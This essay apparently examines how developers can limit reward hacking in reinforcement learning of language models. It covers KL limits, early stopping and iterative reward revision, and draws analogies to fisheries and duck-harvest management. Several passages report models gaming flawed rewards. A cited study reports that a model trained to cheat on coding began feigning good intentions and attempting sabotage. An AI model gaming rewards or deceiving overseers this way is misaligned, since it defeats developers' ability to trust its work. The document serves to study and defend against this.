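A KL budget that is safe for one model may be too large for another. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports on three sizes of the Pythia language model trained with a method that has no KL penalty. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was severely overoptimized at similar distances. Developers should measure the budget on the model they plan to train, and leave a wide margin if they use a limit from a smaller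 pilot model.

A KL budget can also fail if a few outputs earn enormous rewards. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's outputs exploits a flaw in the reward and earns 1,000, while ordinary outputs earn about 1. If the optimized policy produces such an output once in every thousand attempts, the average reward doubles, but the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.006. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence and be no more useful than the starting model.

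This danger seems to have been remote for the two open reward models they tested, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for outputs with unusually high scores, but those they found were extremely unlikely under the starting model. Producing one of these outputs 1 per cent of the time would have meant a KL divergence of about 13 and added less than 0.03 to the average reward. An upper limit on the reward also prevents this failure, so it isn't a concern for simple pass-or-fail checks.

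### Smaller updates and fewer samples

A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, which can change the result of training as well as its speed. Li and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. At one learning rate, hacks went from about 13 to 16 per cent of rewarded answers, a change within the margin of error. At three times that rate, their share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The main drawback of a lower rate is a longer run, and a rate that is too low may leave the model undertrained when the budget runs out.

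Many training algorithms use clipping, which limits how much a single update can change the policy, but small updates still add up. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tightened this limit to one part in ten thousand for its 2.8-billion-parameter model, but the model kept drifting until it was overoptimized. A limit on each update therefore has to be combined with a limit on how far the policy moves in total.

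Deng and colleagues found that sampling fewer outputs per problem also delays hacking. But smaller batches make the model less likely to find rare honest solutions. If the model solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of attempts, a batch of 64 contains a solution 47 per cent of the time, and a batch of 16 only 15 per cent. Cutting the number of samples therefore does the most harm on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn.

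Developers can also restrict the direction of updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* tested a method that keeps only the part of each update within the main directions of change from a clean reference. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and preserved more of the model's performance. But the method requires a trustworthy reference and could block useful learning that the reference doesn't cover.

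### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to end training before the proxy and the target diverge, but it is hard to know when that will happen. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising after the share of correct answers had peaked and begun to fall. The researchers could see the peak because they had the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer can't identify the best stopping point, and overshooting it harms performance. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that real quality may start to fall while the reward is still rising, so a developer can't rely on waiting for the reward to level off.

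*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the target during training. The paper represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a direction in the same space. The developer has to supply an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's.

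Training at first moves straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches the edge of what is possible, it has to turn, and each unit of movement then earns less reward. The rule is to stop when

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is one half, so training stops when the gain falls below half its steepest value. The policy is then moving at more than 60 degrees to the proxy's direction. If the target lies 30 degrees from the proxy on the other side, the angle between the movement and the target is more than 90 degrees, and further training makes the policy worse.

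The researchers tested the rule in thousands of small simulated worlds. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments without the rule, and in none with it. But the rule guards against the worst target that θ allows, so it often stops too soon, losing on average between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The guarantee also disappears if the real angle is larger than θ. In a large model, developers would have to estimate both the angle and the movement from samples, which could take a lot of computation and give noisy results.

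More recent work stops training when a detector flags signs of hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) tested this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty, probably because the penalty also restricted useful changes. This method may stop training too late if the detector misses that kind of hack.

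Another option is to make the exact stopping point matter less. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution, the judge stayed accurate for longer and the model held its peak accuracy for many more steps. The peak also rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. Training was slower because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter and used half of each batch to train the critic. The lower learning rate may explain part of the delay in hacking.

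An overseer can also use a stopping rule to decide when to review the proxy. Karwowski and colleagues describe a procedure that pauses training whenever further training might reduce the true reward. The overseer then obtains a more accurate proxy, with a smaller θ, and training continues until the rule triggers another pause. They prove that this procedure eventually reaches the best policy if each revision brings the proxy closer to the true reward and the remaining error shrinks towards zero.

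## Revise the proxy at each review

Slowing the optimizer gives an overseer more time, but the proxy stays flawed until someone revises it. In AI training, developers who find a flaw must decide which new outputs to label, whether to keep the old labels, and whether to patch the reward model or train a new one. They must also decide whether to keep training the current policy or return to an earlier version. That last decision can matter most, because a policy that has heavily exploited one reward model may never recover under a better one.

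Regular retraining goes back to at least 2022, when Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared several ways to retrain. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, so its score was the target. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, the proxy, on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, in most cases with eight repetitions.

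In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence if each round restarted the policy from its original version. The gap between proxy and true scores narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains flattened after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Three rounds won't always be enough. The theory Wolf and colleagues draw on guarantees steady convergence only if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes a small change in what the policy writes. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition, because a slight shift in scores can give a completely different kind of answer the highest reward.

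### Choosing new data

The most useful outputs to label are the ones the policy produces now, since the old reward model's training data contained few like them. When developers label outputs by comparing them in pairs, a pair in which both use the same exploit teaches the reward model little about it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) therefore pairs the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human experts. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a controller for self-driving cars earned reward for the average speed of traffic, and it learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that no other cars could join and slow the rest down. Comparing this behaviour with ordinary driving makes the flaw obvious. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since the method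 still matched or beat every alternative when the reference was randomly initialized.

### Keeping old data

Wolf and colleagues got the highest true scores when they pooled the comparisons from every round, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Pooling was already ahead in the second round. The amount of data probably explains most of the advantage, because by the fourth round the pooled data contained four times as many comparisons as the latest round alone. A mixture of old and new comparisons, limited to the size of a single round, did only slightly better than the latest data.

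Pooling requires much more training when reviews are frequent. If each review adds the same amount of data and developers retrain on everything collected so far, four reviews take 10 units of training (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), compared with 4 if they train only on the new data. Forty reviews take 820 units instead of 40.

Combining old reward models is an alternative to pooling their data. With proxies of 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models did about as well as using the newest one alone. With 160 million parameters, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling, but both methods require every past reward model to score every output.

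The large judge's preferences never changed in this experiment, so every old comparison stayed correct. It is fair to assume the same when the only problem is exploitation, because an honest answer that was better than a padded one last month is still better. The assumption may fail when the world has changed, as when early catch rates from a less efficient fleet distorted later estimates for northern cod. Before pooling old and new comparisons, an overseer can ask people to relabel a small sample of the old ones. If they now often disagree with the old labels, the overseer should discard the old data.

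Retraining also makes scores hard to compare over time. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the rankings, so two equally good reward models can give very different numbers. Wolf and colleagues rescale each model's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before comparing them. Developers can also save a fixed set of outputs and score it with every version of the proxy. This preserves a comparable record over time, which many states lost when they introduced new reading tests.

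### Patching the reward

A patch keeps the existing proxy and adds a correction:

revised reward = original reward + correction

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn the correction from all the preferences collected so far. Their method discourages changes where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour. Suppose the original reward gives the blocked on-ramp 10 points and ordinary driving 7, but people prefer ordinary driving. Raising ordinary driving to 11 would fix the ranking, but it would also reward ordinary drivers' mediocre habits. Lowering the blocked on-ramp to 6 avoids this. The method weakens both tendencies over successive rounds, in case the original reward has other kinds of error.

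They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small game about watering tomatoes. In all four tasks it did at least as well as learning a reward from scratch, generally with fewer preferences. The evidence comes from three runs per method, with preferences that a computer generated from the true reward. When they trained for longer against the final patched reward, the results held up in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance in the insulin task eventually got worse.

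Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, patch a reward model while training continues. In their method, Dynalize, a language model reviews 32 outputs every five training steps, two for each of 16 prompts. It looks for bad habits among the outputs that the reward model favours. If it finds the same habit under at least two prompts, it can write a penalty, and each review adds at most one. A smaller model then checks every training output against the active penalties:

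reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

When none of the outputs checked at a step triggers a penalty, Dynalize removes it.

The reward model is a standard type in which a lead of d points means a predicted chance of 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)) that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. An answer with one penalty therefore beats a clean answer only if its predicted chance of being preferred, before the penalty, is above 62 per cent. With four penalties, that chance must be above 88 per cent. A penalty discourages a habit without forbidding it, which suits habits that are harmless in small numbers.

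Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. They estimated true quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

| Task and benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
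| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench (0–100) | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone produced higher reward-model scores and worse answers. By the end, about 60 per cent of the trained model's counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic". With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty covered it. The most common habits then persisted at low rates, while rarer ones disappeared within a few steps.

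The scores with penalties also slipped a little from their peak, so the penalties slowed the decline but did not stop it. The comparison appears to use one run per method for each task. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, but two other judges confirmed the counselling result.

A sample of 32 is small for catching an exploit early. If a habit appears in 5 per cent of outputs, spread evenly across prompts, it has only a 47 per cent chance of appearing in responses to at least two prompts at a given review, even if the reviewing model always recognizes it. At 20 per cent of outputs, the chance is 99 per cent. In the fastest CHERRL run, the habit would take about 16 steps to grow from 5 to 20 per cent, which leaves time for three reviews if they are five steps apart. Five steps therefore seems a sensible interval for an exploit that grows that fast. However,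 Baldo and colleagues tested no other interval, so we can't tell from their results whether a review every 20 steps would have worked as well.

### Updating the reward model at every step

Some methods revise the reward model as often as the policy. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this while training small language models on mathematics problems. Its reward model is given the correct answer to each problem and scores the policy's solution on whether it reaches that answer. At each step, *Cooper* takes a solution that a rule-based checker accepts and uses a language model to rewrite it so that it ends in a wrong answer. It then trains the reward model to score the original above the rewritten version.

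Without these updates, the policy's reward shot up to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and its accuracy on a test called MATH500 collapsed. With them, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. For the larger of two policies, the final average over five tests was 58.0 per cent with updates and 29.2 per cent with the fixed reward model. (The paper prints 38.9 for the fixed model, which doesn't match its five listed scores.)

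The updates depended on a reliable source of correct examples. In a preliminary test, 96 per cent of the solutions the checker accepted were correct, although it rejected 37 per cent of all correct solutions. Using the checker directly as the reward gave an average of 57.5 per cent, so the more elaborate method gained only half a percentage point. That method would be most useful for tasks where a checker can confirm some good answers but misses too many to serve as the reward.

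Video generation needs even faster revision. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against a fixed reward model that scores unfinished videos in compressed form. Without a safeguard keeping the generator close to real data, its videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100, while the reward rose. Their remedy is to update the reward model five to ten times for every generator update, using the generator's latest videos and real videos of high and low quality.

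Frequent updates weren't enough on their own. In one run, the share of videos with noticeable movement rose from 68 to 90 per cent by step 300, then fell to 19 per cent by step 750. The generator had learned to make nearly static videos, which score well on consistency between frames. Su and colleagues then changed the objective so that the generator earned no reward for scoring higher than a real video made for the same prompt, and had to keep its videos' internal features close to those of the real one. With both changes, 87 per cent of videos had noticeable movement at step 600. But this version started from a shared checkpoint at step 400, so the test was too short to show that it would avoid a later collapse.

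Frequent reviews therefore don't make up for weak evidence about the target. Hong and colleagues could confirm correct solutions at every step. The video researchers' reward model could barely distinguish generated videos from real ones, so they had to tie the generator to real examples.

### Continuing or going back

After revising the reward, developers have to choose which model to resume training from. Wolf and colleagues tried three starting points for each new round: the original model, the latest policy, and a blend of the latest policy's weights with its weights from the start of the round just finished.

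Restarting from the original model was the most robust choice, and continuing from the latest policy did worst. Policies that continued overoptimized again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies improved every round with the same method of combining data. Blending led to steady improvement on average, but the most heavily overoptimized runs did not recover.

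One reason is that long training had reduced the variety of the policy's answers. The arithmetic of Dynalize shows why this weakens a late patch. The training algorithm judges each answer against the average of the 16 for its prompt, so a penalty has no effect if all 16 contain the exploit. If the exploit appears independently in 95 per cent of answers, 44 per cent of the groups contain no clean answer to reinforce. If it appears in 99 per cent of answers, 85 per cent of the groups contain no clean answer. At 60 per cent, nearly every group contains at least one.

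Learning to exploit a proxy can also change a model's other behaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about ways to cheat and trained it on real coding environments where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to feign good intentions, cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, although the training didn't reward any of this. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

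Repairing the coding checks at that point would remove the reward for cheating but not necessarily the other behaviour. Tests that resemble the repair training could also wrongly suggest that the problem had gone, even if it remained. The researchers found that more varied safety training helped, so a late repair can still help. Telling the model during training that the cheats were acceptable in that setting also helped. The researchers had deliberately taught the model about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce the same result.

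Going back to an earlier policy discards training. In Wolf and colleagues' most robust method, only the last 6,000 of 24,000 training steps contributed directly to the final policy. The earlier steps produced data for better reward models. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the exploit appeared, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, discards less. If developers save the policy at every review and the run continues during the repair, returning to the last clean review loses T + L steps, or 23 steps with an interval of 13 and a lag of 10. They should first search the checkpoint's outputs for the exploit, because the earlier review may have missed it.

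Dynalize and Cooper both continued with the same policy and still did better than training with a fixed reward. They revised the reward at least every five steps, whereas each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds lasted 6,000 steps. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results are consistent with continuing when the exploit is still uncommon and going back when it has spread to most outputs or the policy has begun to misbehave in other ways.

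### When people anticipate the revisions

People can adapt to the revisions as well as to the current proxy. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, modeled this with two learners, a decision-maker who updates a rule and a population that adapts to it. In such games, the leader moves first, expecting the follower to make its best reply.

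They prove that if either the decision-maker or the population updates much more slowly than the other, the slower side becomes the leader, and the two settle at the outcome that is best for that side when it moves first. The faster side has time to find its best reply between the slower side's moves, so the slower side learns to choose with that reply in mind.

A spam filter is one example. If the filter stays the same for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the company retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, getting past the current filter is almost worthless. Spammers then have to choose emails that will still get clicks after the filter has adapted.

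Being faster isn't always an advantage. In one of the paper's examples, a firm predicts an outcome from people's characteristics by linear regression, and people can shift those characteristics by up to B units to raise their predictions. If the true effect has size 1 and B is 2, the results are:

| Faster side | Firm's avoidable error | People's gain |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Firm | 0.25 | 0.50 |

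Both sides do better when the people are slower. A fast firm gives a characteristic less weight as soon as people inflate it, so they learn to inflate it by one unit instead of two. If B is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

In other games, an overseer loses by being fast. Suppose a state can use a thorough reading test or a cheap one, and schools can teach reading or drill for the test. With invented payoffs:

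| | Schools teach | Schools drill |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough test | State 3, schools 2 | State 1, schools 1 |
| Cheap test | State 4, schools 3 | State 2, schools 4 |

A slow state can commit to the thorough test. Schools then do best by teaching, and the state gets a payoff of 3. A fast state chooses again after seeing what schools do, and it always prefers the cheap test at that point. Schools know this and drill, so the state gets only 2. Constant revision can destroy the value of a promise to keep a demanding standard when that promise would change behaviour.

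People can also exploit the revision process itself. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and logged back in once fares had risen. The faster the algorithm reacts to supply, the sooner the drivers can profit.

Several assumptions limit how well the theorem applies to an overseer. It requires a large difference in speed, and in the simulations the faster side made 100 or 200 updates for each update by the slower side. It also assumes that the decision-maker can measure its own losses accurately and update without penalty. Lag matters too, because an agency that reviews a fishery every year but takes three years to change a quota isn't fast in the relevant sense.

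The theorem also requires the population to learn from the effects of past revisions. Spammers, schools and firms can do this, but a standard training algorithm doesn't, so the theorem is little help in choosing the interval for an ordinary training run. Finally, the theorem assumes that the population's speed is fixed. If both sides could choose their speed and both wanted to lead, each might wait for the other to move.

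### Does revision only move the flaw?

A sceptic might argue that each revision closes one loophole and the optimizer finds another, as Hanoi's rat hunters did when the bounty moved from corpses to tails. Baldo and colleagues offer some support for this. They used the habits that Dynalize had found in the counselling task to retrain the reward model, adding about 15,000 new pairs to about 30,000 original comparisons. Each new pair had one answer that triggered no penalties and another that triggered at least one penalty.

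When a new policy was trained on this reward model alone, its benchmark scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Retraining had changed the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent, so that test did not indicate how exploitable either version was.

When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, they found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. But several closely match earlier ones, such as the penalties for asking several questions at once and for restating the client's words at length before a question. The retraining seems to have left some old flaws in place and exposed new ones. One new penalty was for curt replies such as "Night." These replies may be an overcorrection, since many of the original penalties were for padding.

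This was a single revision with no new human judgements. The preferred answer in each new pair also had to score highly under the original reward model, so any flaw that Dynalize hadn't discovered could carry over to the new version. The experiment is good evidence that fixing a list of known exploits isn't enough. It is weaker evidence against repeated revision with new judgements of quality. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, that kind of revision raised the true score, though by less each time.

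Revision can also be worthwhile if there are always more flaws to exploit. The cost rule already assumes that exploitation starts again after every correction. In the earlier example, where the loss grows by 50 cents a step, reviews every 20 steps with a lag of 10 keep the loss to at most $15 a step. Without a correction, it would reach $100 a step after 200 steps.

That argument fails if each new exploit is more harmful, spreads faster or is harder to detect than the last. A policy that has lost its obvious exploits may be left with ones that reviewers can't recognize, and the review record would then look better as the answers got worse. None of these experiments measured whether later exploits were harder to find. Developers can check for this problem with a quality measure that they don't use in the reward or its revisions. If that measure falls while reviews find fewer exploits, developers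 need a different way of checking for exploits.

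## Test the schedule in simulation and learn from each cycle

Revising a proxy changes what the optimizer does next, and so what the next review will find. The safety and cost rules leave this out because they treat each interval as independent of the last. An overseer can test a schedule more thoroughly by simulating many review cycles in a row, as fisheries scientists do to compare assessment schedules. The overseer can then keep improving the schedule by comparing each cycle's forecast with what happened, as the managers of duck hunting in the United States have done since 1995.

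### How a closed-loop simulation works

Agencies can't try out rival schedules on a real fish stock, so scientists try them on simulated ones. In a closed-loop simulation, each decision changes the simulated stock, and the next measurement comes from the changed stock. Klibansky, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating procedures for updating catch advice between stock assessments of reef fishes*, divide the process into five parts:

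1. An operating model stands in for the real world. It contains the true number of fish, which the simulated managers never see.
2. An observation model generates survey and catch data from the true stock, with realistic errors.
3. An estimating model, usually a simplified stock assessment, uses those data to estimate the size of the stock.
4. A fixed rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
5. An implementation model works out what boats actually catch, and the operating model removes those fish from the true stock.

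The loop then repeats with the remaining fish. Scientists can add a lag by withholding recent data, and Klibansky and colleagues leave the last two years out of every simulated assessment. They judge a schedule mainly by the true stock, because a faulty assessment can show a healthy stock while the true one is collapsing.

Nobody knows exactly how many fish die naturally or how well a depleted stock reproduces. Scientists therefore repeat the test with several operating models, each based on different assumptions about these unknowns. A schedule that works in only one model is a poor choice, because managers can't tell which model matches the real stock.

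### Fisheries tests of assessment frequency

The sandbar shark, a slow-growing coastal species, seems to need few assessments. Peterson, Wilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Altered Stock Assessment Frequency*, compared intervals of 1, 5, 10 and 15 years between assessments. They combined six sets of assumptions about the shark's biology with three about catches outside the managers' control, and ran each combination 100 times over 100 simulated years.

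When the limit covered both commercial and recreational catches, overfishing occurred in about 6 per cent of years when assessments were up to ten years apart, and in 9 per cent when they were 15 years apart. Uncontrolled catches mattered much more than the interval. If Mexican and recreational catches grew along with the stock, overfishing occurred in about 36 per cent of years, however often scientists assessed the stock. Peterson and colleagues conclude that an interval of ten years or more would be reasonable. Scientists have assessed the real stock every 4.75 years on average.

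One result is a reason for more caution. In a world where the depleted stock reproduced poorly, the stock collapsed in none of the 100 runs with annual assessments, but in 12 with five-year intervals, 14 with ten-year intervals and 7 with 15-year intervals. The differences among the three longer intervals could be chance, but the difference between 0 and 12 almost certainly isn't. No other combination of assumptions produced a collapse, so these collapses barely affect an average across all the worlds. An overseer who must avoid collapse should look at how a schedule performs in the worst plausible world, and then consider how plausible that world is.

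In simulations of lake whitefish in the Great Lakes, however, less frequent assessments reduced catches, made them vary more from year to year, and raised the risk of depletion. Populations with low productivity were the most sensitive. Even so, a suitable fishing target helped these populations more than frequent assessments or removing a one-year lag.

*Valuing changes in frequency of fish stock assessments* (2019) simulated catch limits for summer flounder from 2015 to 2040 and added up the economic benefits to commercial and recreational fishing. The gains from updating every year instead of every five years, and from cutting the data lag from two years to one, exceeded the added expense. Sylvia's simulation, which modelled its fast-growing stock on the same species, found that longer intervals reduced catch only modestly. The two results are compatible, because a 2 per cent loss of catch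 costs a $50 million fishery $1 million a year.

*Can less be more?* (2016) used data from two real stocks, blue whiting and Norwegian spring-spawning herring, and removed surveys and assessments to see how the estimates changed. Most differences were small, and surveying every second year did little harm. The largest errors generally came when there was no survey in the year of the assessment, so an agency that cuts back on surveys should keep them in the years it does assessments. Comparing estimates doesn't show how the fish would have responded to the resulting quotas, and the paper recommends thorough closed-loop tests alongside any cutback.

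### Why the results differ

According to Peterson and colleagues' review of earlier studies, infrequent assessments do less harm both to long-lived species that reproduce slowly and to more productive populations. Both findings can hold because the pace of a species' life limits how much the stock can change between reviews, while its productivity determines how large an error it can survive. The simulated shark stock that collapsed changed slowly but had very little margin for error.

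Measurement noise also limits what a new review can add. Suppose an old and a new measurement have the same typical error, e, and the stock has changed by δ in between. The new measurement alone has an expected squared error of e². The average of the two has an expected squared error of

e² ÷ 2 + δ² ÷ 4

Averaging the old and new measurements is therefore more accurate than using the new one alone until δ reaches about 1.4e. If the typical error is 20 per cent, a stock that changes by 3 per cent a year takes about nine years to reach that point, and one that changes by 15 per cent a year takes about two.

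Porbeagle, another shark whose numbers change slowly, shows this effect. In *Preliminary Closed-Loop Simulations for Northeast Porbeagle*, Taylor, Ortiz and colleagues (2022) tested 25 management procedures at intervals from 1 to 20 years. Procedures that reacted directly to a survey index or to the lengths of caught fish generally protected the stock better when managers applied them less often, up to intervals of 7 to 10 years. They attribute this to short-term changes in the data being mostly measurement error.

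Some procedures that estimated the stock with a population model got worse instead. With one, the chance of keeping the stock above a fifth of its unfished size fell from 88 per cent with annual assessments to 70 per cent with assessments every 20 years. A likely reason for the contrast is that a population model combines many years of data, so a single bad reading affects it less. The simulated worlds closely resembled the existing assessment, which may have made some procedures look better than they are. Taylor and colleagues conclude that scientists have to test the interval case by case.

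Data quality has no consistent effect across these studies. In Sylvia's simulation, long intervals did more harm when the data were poor, but for lake whitefish, data quality barely changed the effect of assessment frequency. Differences in how the assessment models smooth their data might explain the inconsistency, but none of the studies tested that directly.

The value of frequent review also depends on the harvest rule. Klibansky and colleagues simulated four reef fish from the south-eastern United States with assessments every 1, 5 and 10 years, and found similar stock sizes and total catches in most cases. The exception was red porgy, an already depleted stock, when the rule aimed for 25 per cent more fishing than the usual target. Under that rule, it avoided a crash in more than half of the runs only with annual assessments. Frequent review is most valuable when the rule leaves little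 room for error, so an overseer who can't review often should choose a more cautious rule.

### Cheap updates between full assessments

An agency doesn't have to choose between a full assessment and an old catch limit. In the years between assessments, it can adjust the limit with a survey index. The simpler of the two formulas that Klibansky and colleagues tested is

next year's limit = limit from last assessment × (recent index ÷ index at that assessment)

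The recent index is the average of the last three years, which smooths out some of the noise. Suppose the assessment set a limit of 1,000 tonnes when the index stood at 50. If the recent average is 40, the new limit is 1,000 × 40 ÷ 50, or 800 tonnes. The second formula uses only the latest year's index and adds the index's standard deviation to the top and bottom of the fraction, so a noisier index leads to smaller adjustments. If the latest index is also 40 and the standard deviation is 10, the new limit is 1,000 × 50 ÷ 60, or 833 tonnes.

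*The interim management procedure approach for assessed stocks* (Huynh, Hordyk and colleagues, 2020) found, in simulations of three kinds of fish life history, that such updates did about as well as annual assessments, whether full assessments came every five or every ten years. The updates often produced larger catches than a limit that stayed fixed for ten years, for example when the stock was depleted. Their advantage over fixed limits was smaller when full assessments came every five years.

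The updates also worked in simulated worlds where the index didn't fall in proportion to the stock. The power law for hyperstability helps to explain why. If b is 0.5, halving the stock lowers the index to 71 per cent of its old value, so the update cuts the catch by 29 per cent. That cut is too small, but a fixed limit wouldn't fall at all. If the index rose as the stock shrank, as trawler catch rates did for northern cod, the update would raise the limit and deplete the stock faster. Klibansky and colleagues used only indices from research surveys, which fishing boats can't influence.

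Klibansky and colleagues were less enthusiastic about the updates than Huynh and colleagues. In their simulations, the updates did little better than fixed limits and made catches more variable. They also compared the work involved. A full assessment takes its lead analyst 16 to 21 weeks, and an update takes about one. One assessment and nine updates over ten years would take about 27 weeks, compared with 180 for annual assessments. Full assessments every six or seven years, with no updates, would also take about 27 weeks per decade.

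The saving also depends on how managers handle the results. In the Gulf of Mexico, developing and adopting a change to a management plan can take 12 to 16 months. If every update must go through that process, yearly updates will mean more work for everyone except the scientists, who will have less. An agency can avoid this by approving the formula once and using it to set the limit each year.

### Learning which model is right

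Scientists can use simulation to compare the possible versions of a system they have thought of, but not to find out which one is real. In adaptive management, managers try to find out by managing the system. They state competing models of how it works, act on their best current judgement, monitor the result and update their confidence in each model. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues set out the approach in 1978, and Carl Walters developed it further in a 1986 book.

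Duck managers long disagreed about one such question, whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly removes ducks that would have died anyway, leaving more food and space for the rest. The first hypothesis calls for more cautious hunting seasons. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes how the programme gives a weight to each model of the rival hypotheses, records what each one predicts for the next count, and raises the weights of the models that come closest.

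Suppose two models start with equal weights. The first predicts 8.0 million ducks and the second 8.6 million, each with a standard error of 0.5 million, and the survey finds 8.1 million. That count is about 1.6 times as likely under the first model, so the first model's weight rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If the true standard error is 1 million, the weight should rise only to 53 per cent. Managers who overlook some of the prediction error will therefore become confident too quickly. In 2002 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2002) changed its updating procedure to include every source of prediction error.

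This form of adaptive management is passive, because managers choose the season that looks best and learn from whatever happens. In the active form, they choose some actions partly to learn from them, for instance by alternating very short and very long seasons. Johnson, Kendall and colleagues (2002) compared the two in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests* and expected the passive form to do nearly as well for mallards. That conclusion depends on the models, objectives and season options in use at the time. Active experiments should be more useful where the options differ greatly and the rival models recommend very different actions.

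### Two cycles in duck hunting

Each spring, the duck programme's survey crews count ducks and ponds, and its rule uses the counts to choose one of a few packages of season lengths and bag limits, from closed to liberal. The 2024 survey found 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds, so the rule prescribed the liberal package for the 2025 season in the two central flyways (the regions used to manage migrating birds). Under that package, the Service expects hunters to take about 11 per cent of adult male mallards from this population.

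A slower cycle revises the rule itself. The Service's reports and its *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) record revisions such as these:

| Year | Revision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Corrected the growth rates in the mallard models | Estimates were too high by 11 per cent for one population and 16 per cent for another |
| 2003 | Dropped the "very restrictive" season | Hunters were expected to take about as many ducks as in a restrictive season |
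| 2004 | Changed the rule for pintails | Record low numbers had led managers to override it in 2002 and 2003 |
| 2023 | Removed competition with mallards from the black duck model | It didn't improve the predictions |
| 2025 | Adopted an interim rule for pintails | New population model, and interest in a three-bird daily limit |

Most of these revisions responded to evidence that part of the rule wasn't working. The interim pintail rule also has a built-in review. It applies until there have been three seasons with a three-bird limit, with two years allowed for analysis and a full evaluation. Counting seasons makes more sense than setting a date, because the rule might not allow three birds for several years, and a review after, say, four years could then have no three-bird seasons to evaluate.

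In August 2026 the Service separated the yearly decision from most of its paperwork. Before then it published at least four rulemaking documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 each year's final document appeared, on average, seven days before hunting began. The Service now issues a memorandum every three years, or sooner if the rule prescribes a change. Biologists still survey the birds and apply the rule every year.

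The new process also makes it easier to tighten limits than to loosen them. In an urgent biological situation, managers can set stricter limits than the rule prescribes and explain them in the memorandum, but more generous limits require a formal revision of the rule. Canada's 50% rule for groundfish did the opposite, delaying cuts and allowing immediate increases. Exceptions in either direction have been rare, and managers have followed the general duck rule every year since 1995.

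### How much the duck programme has learned

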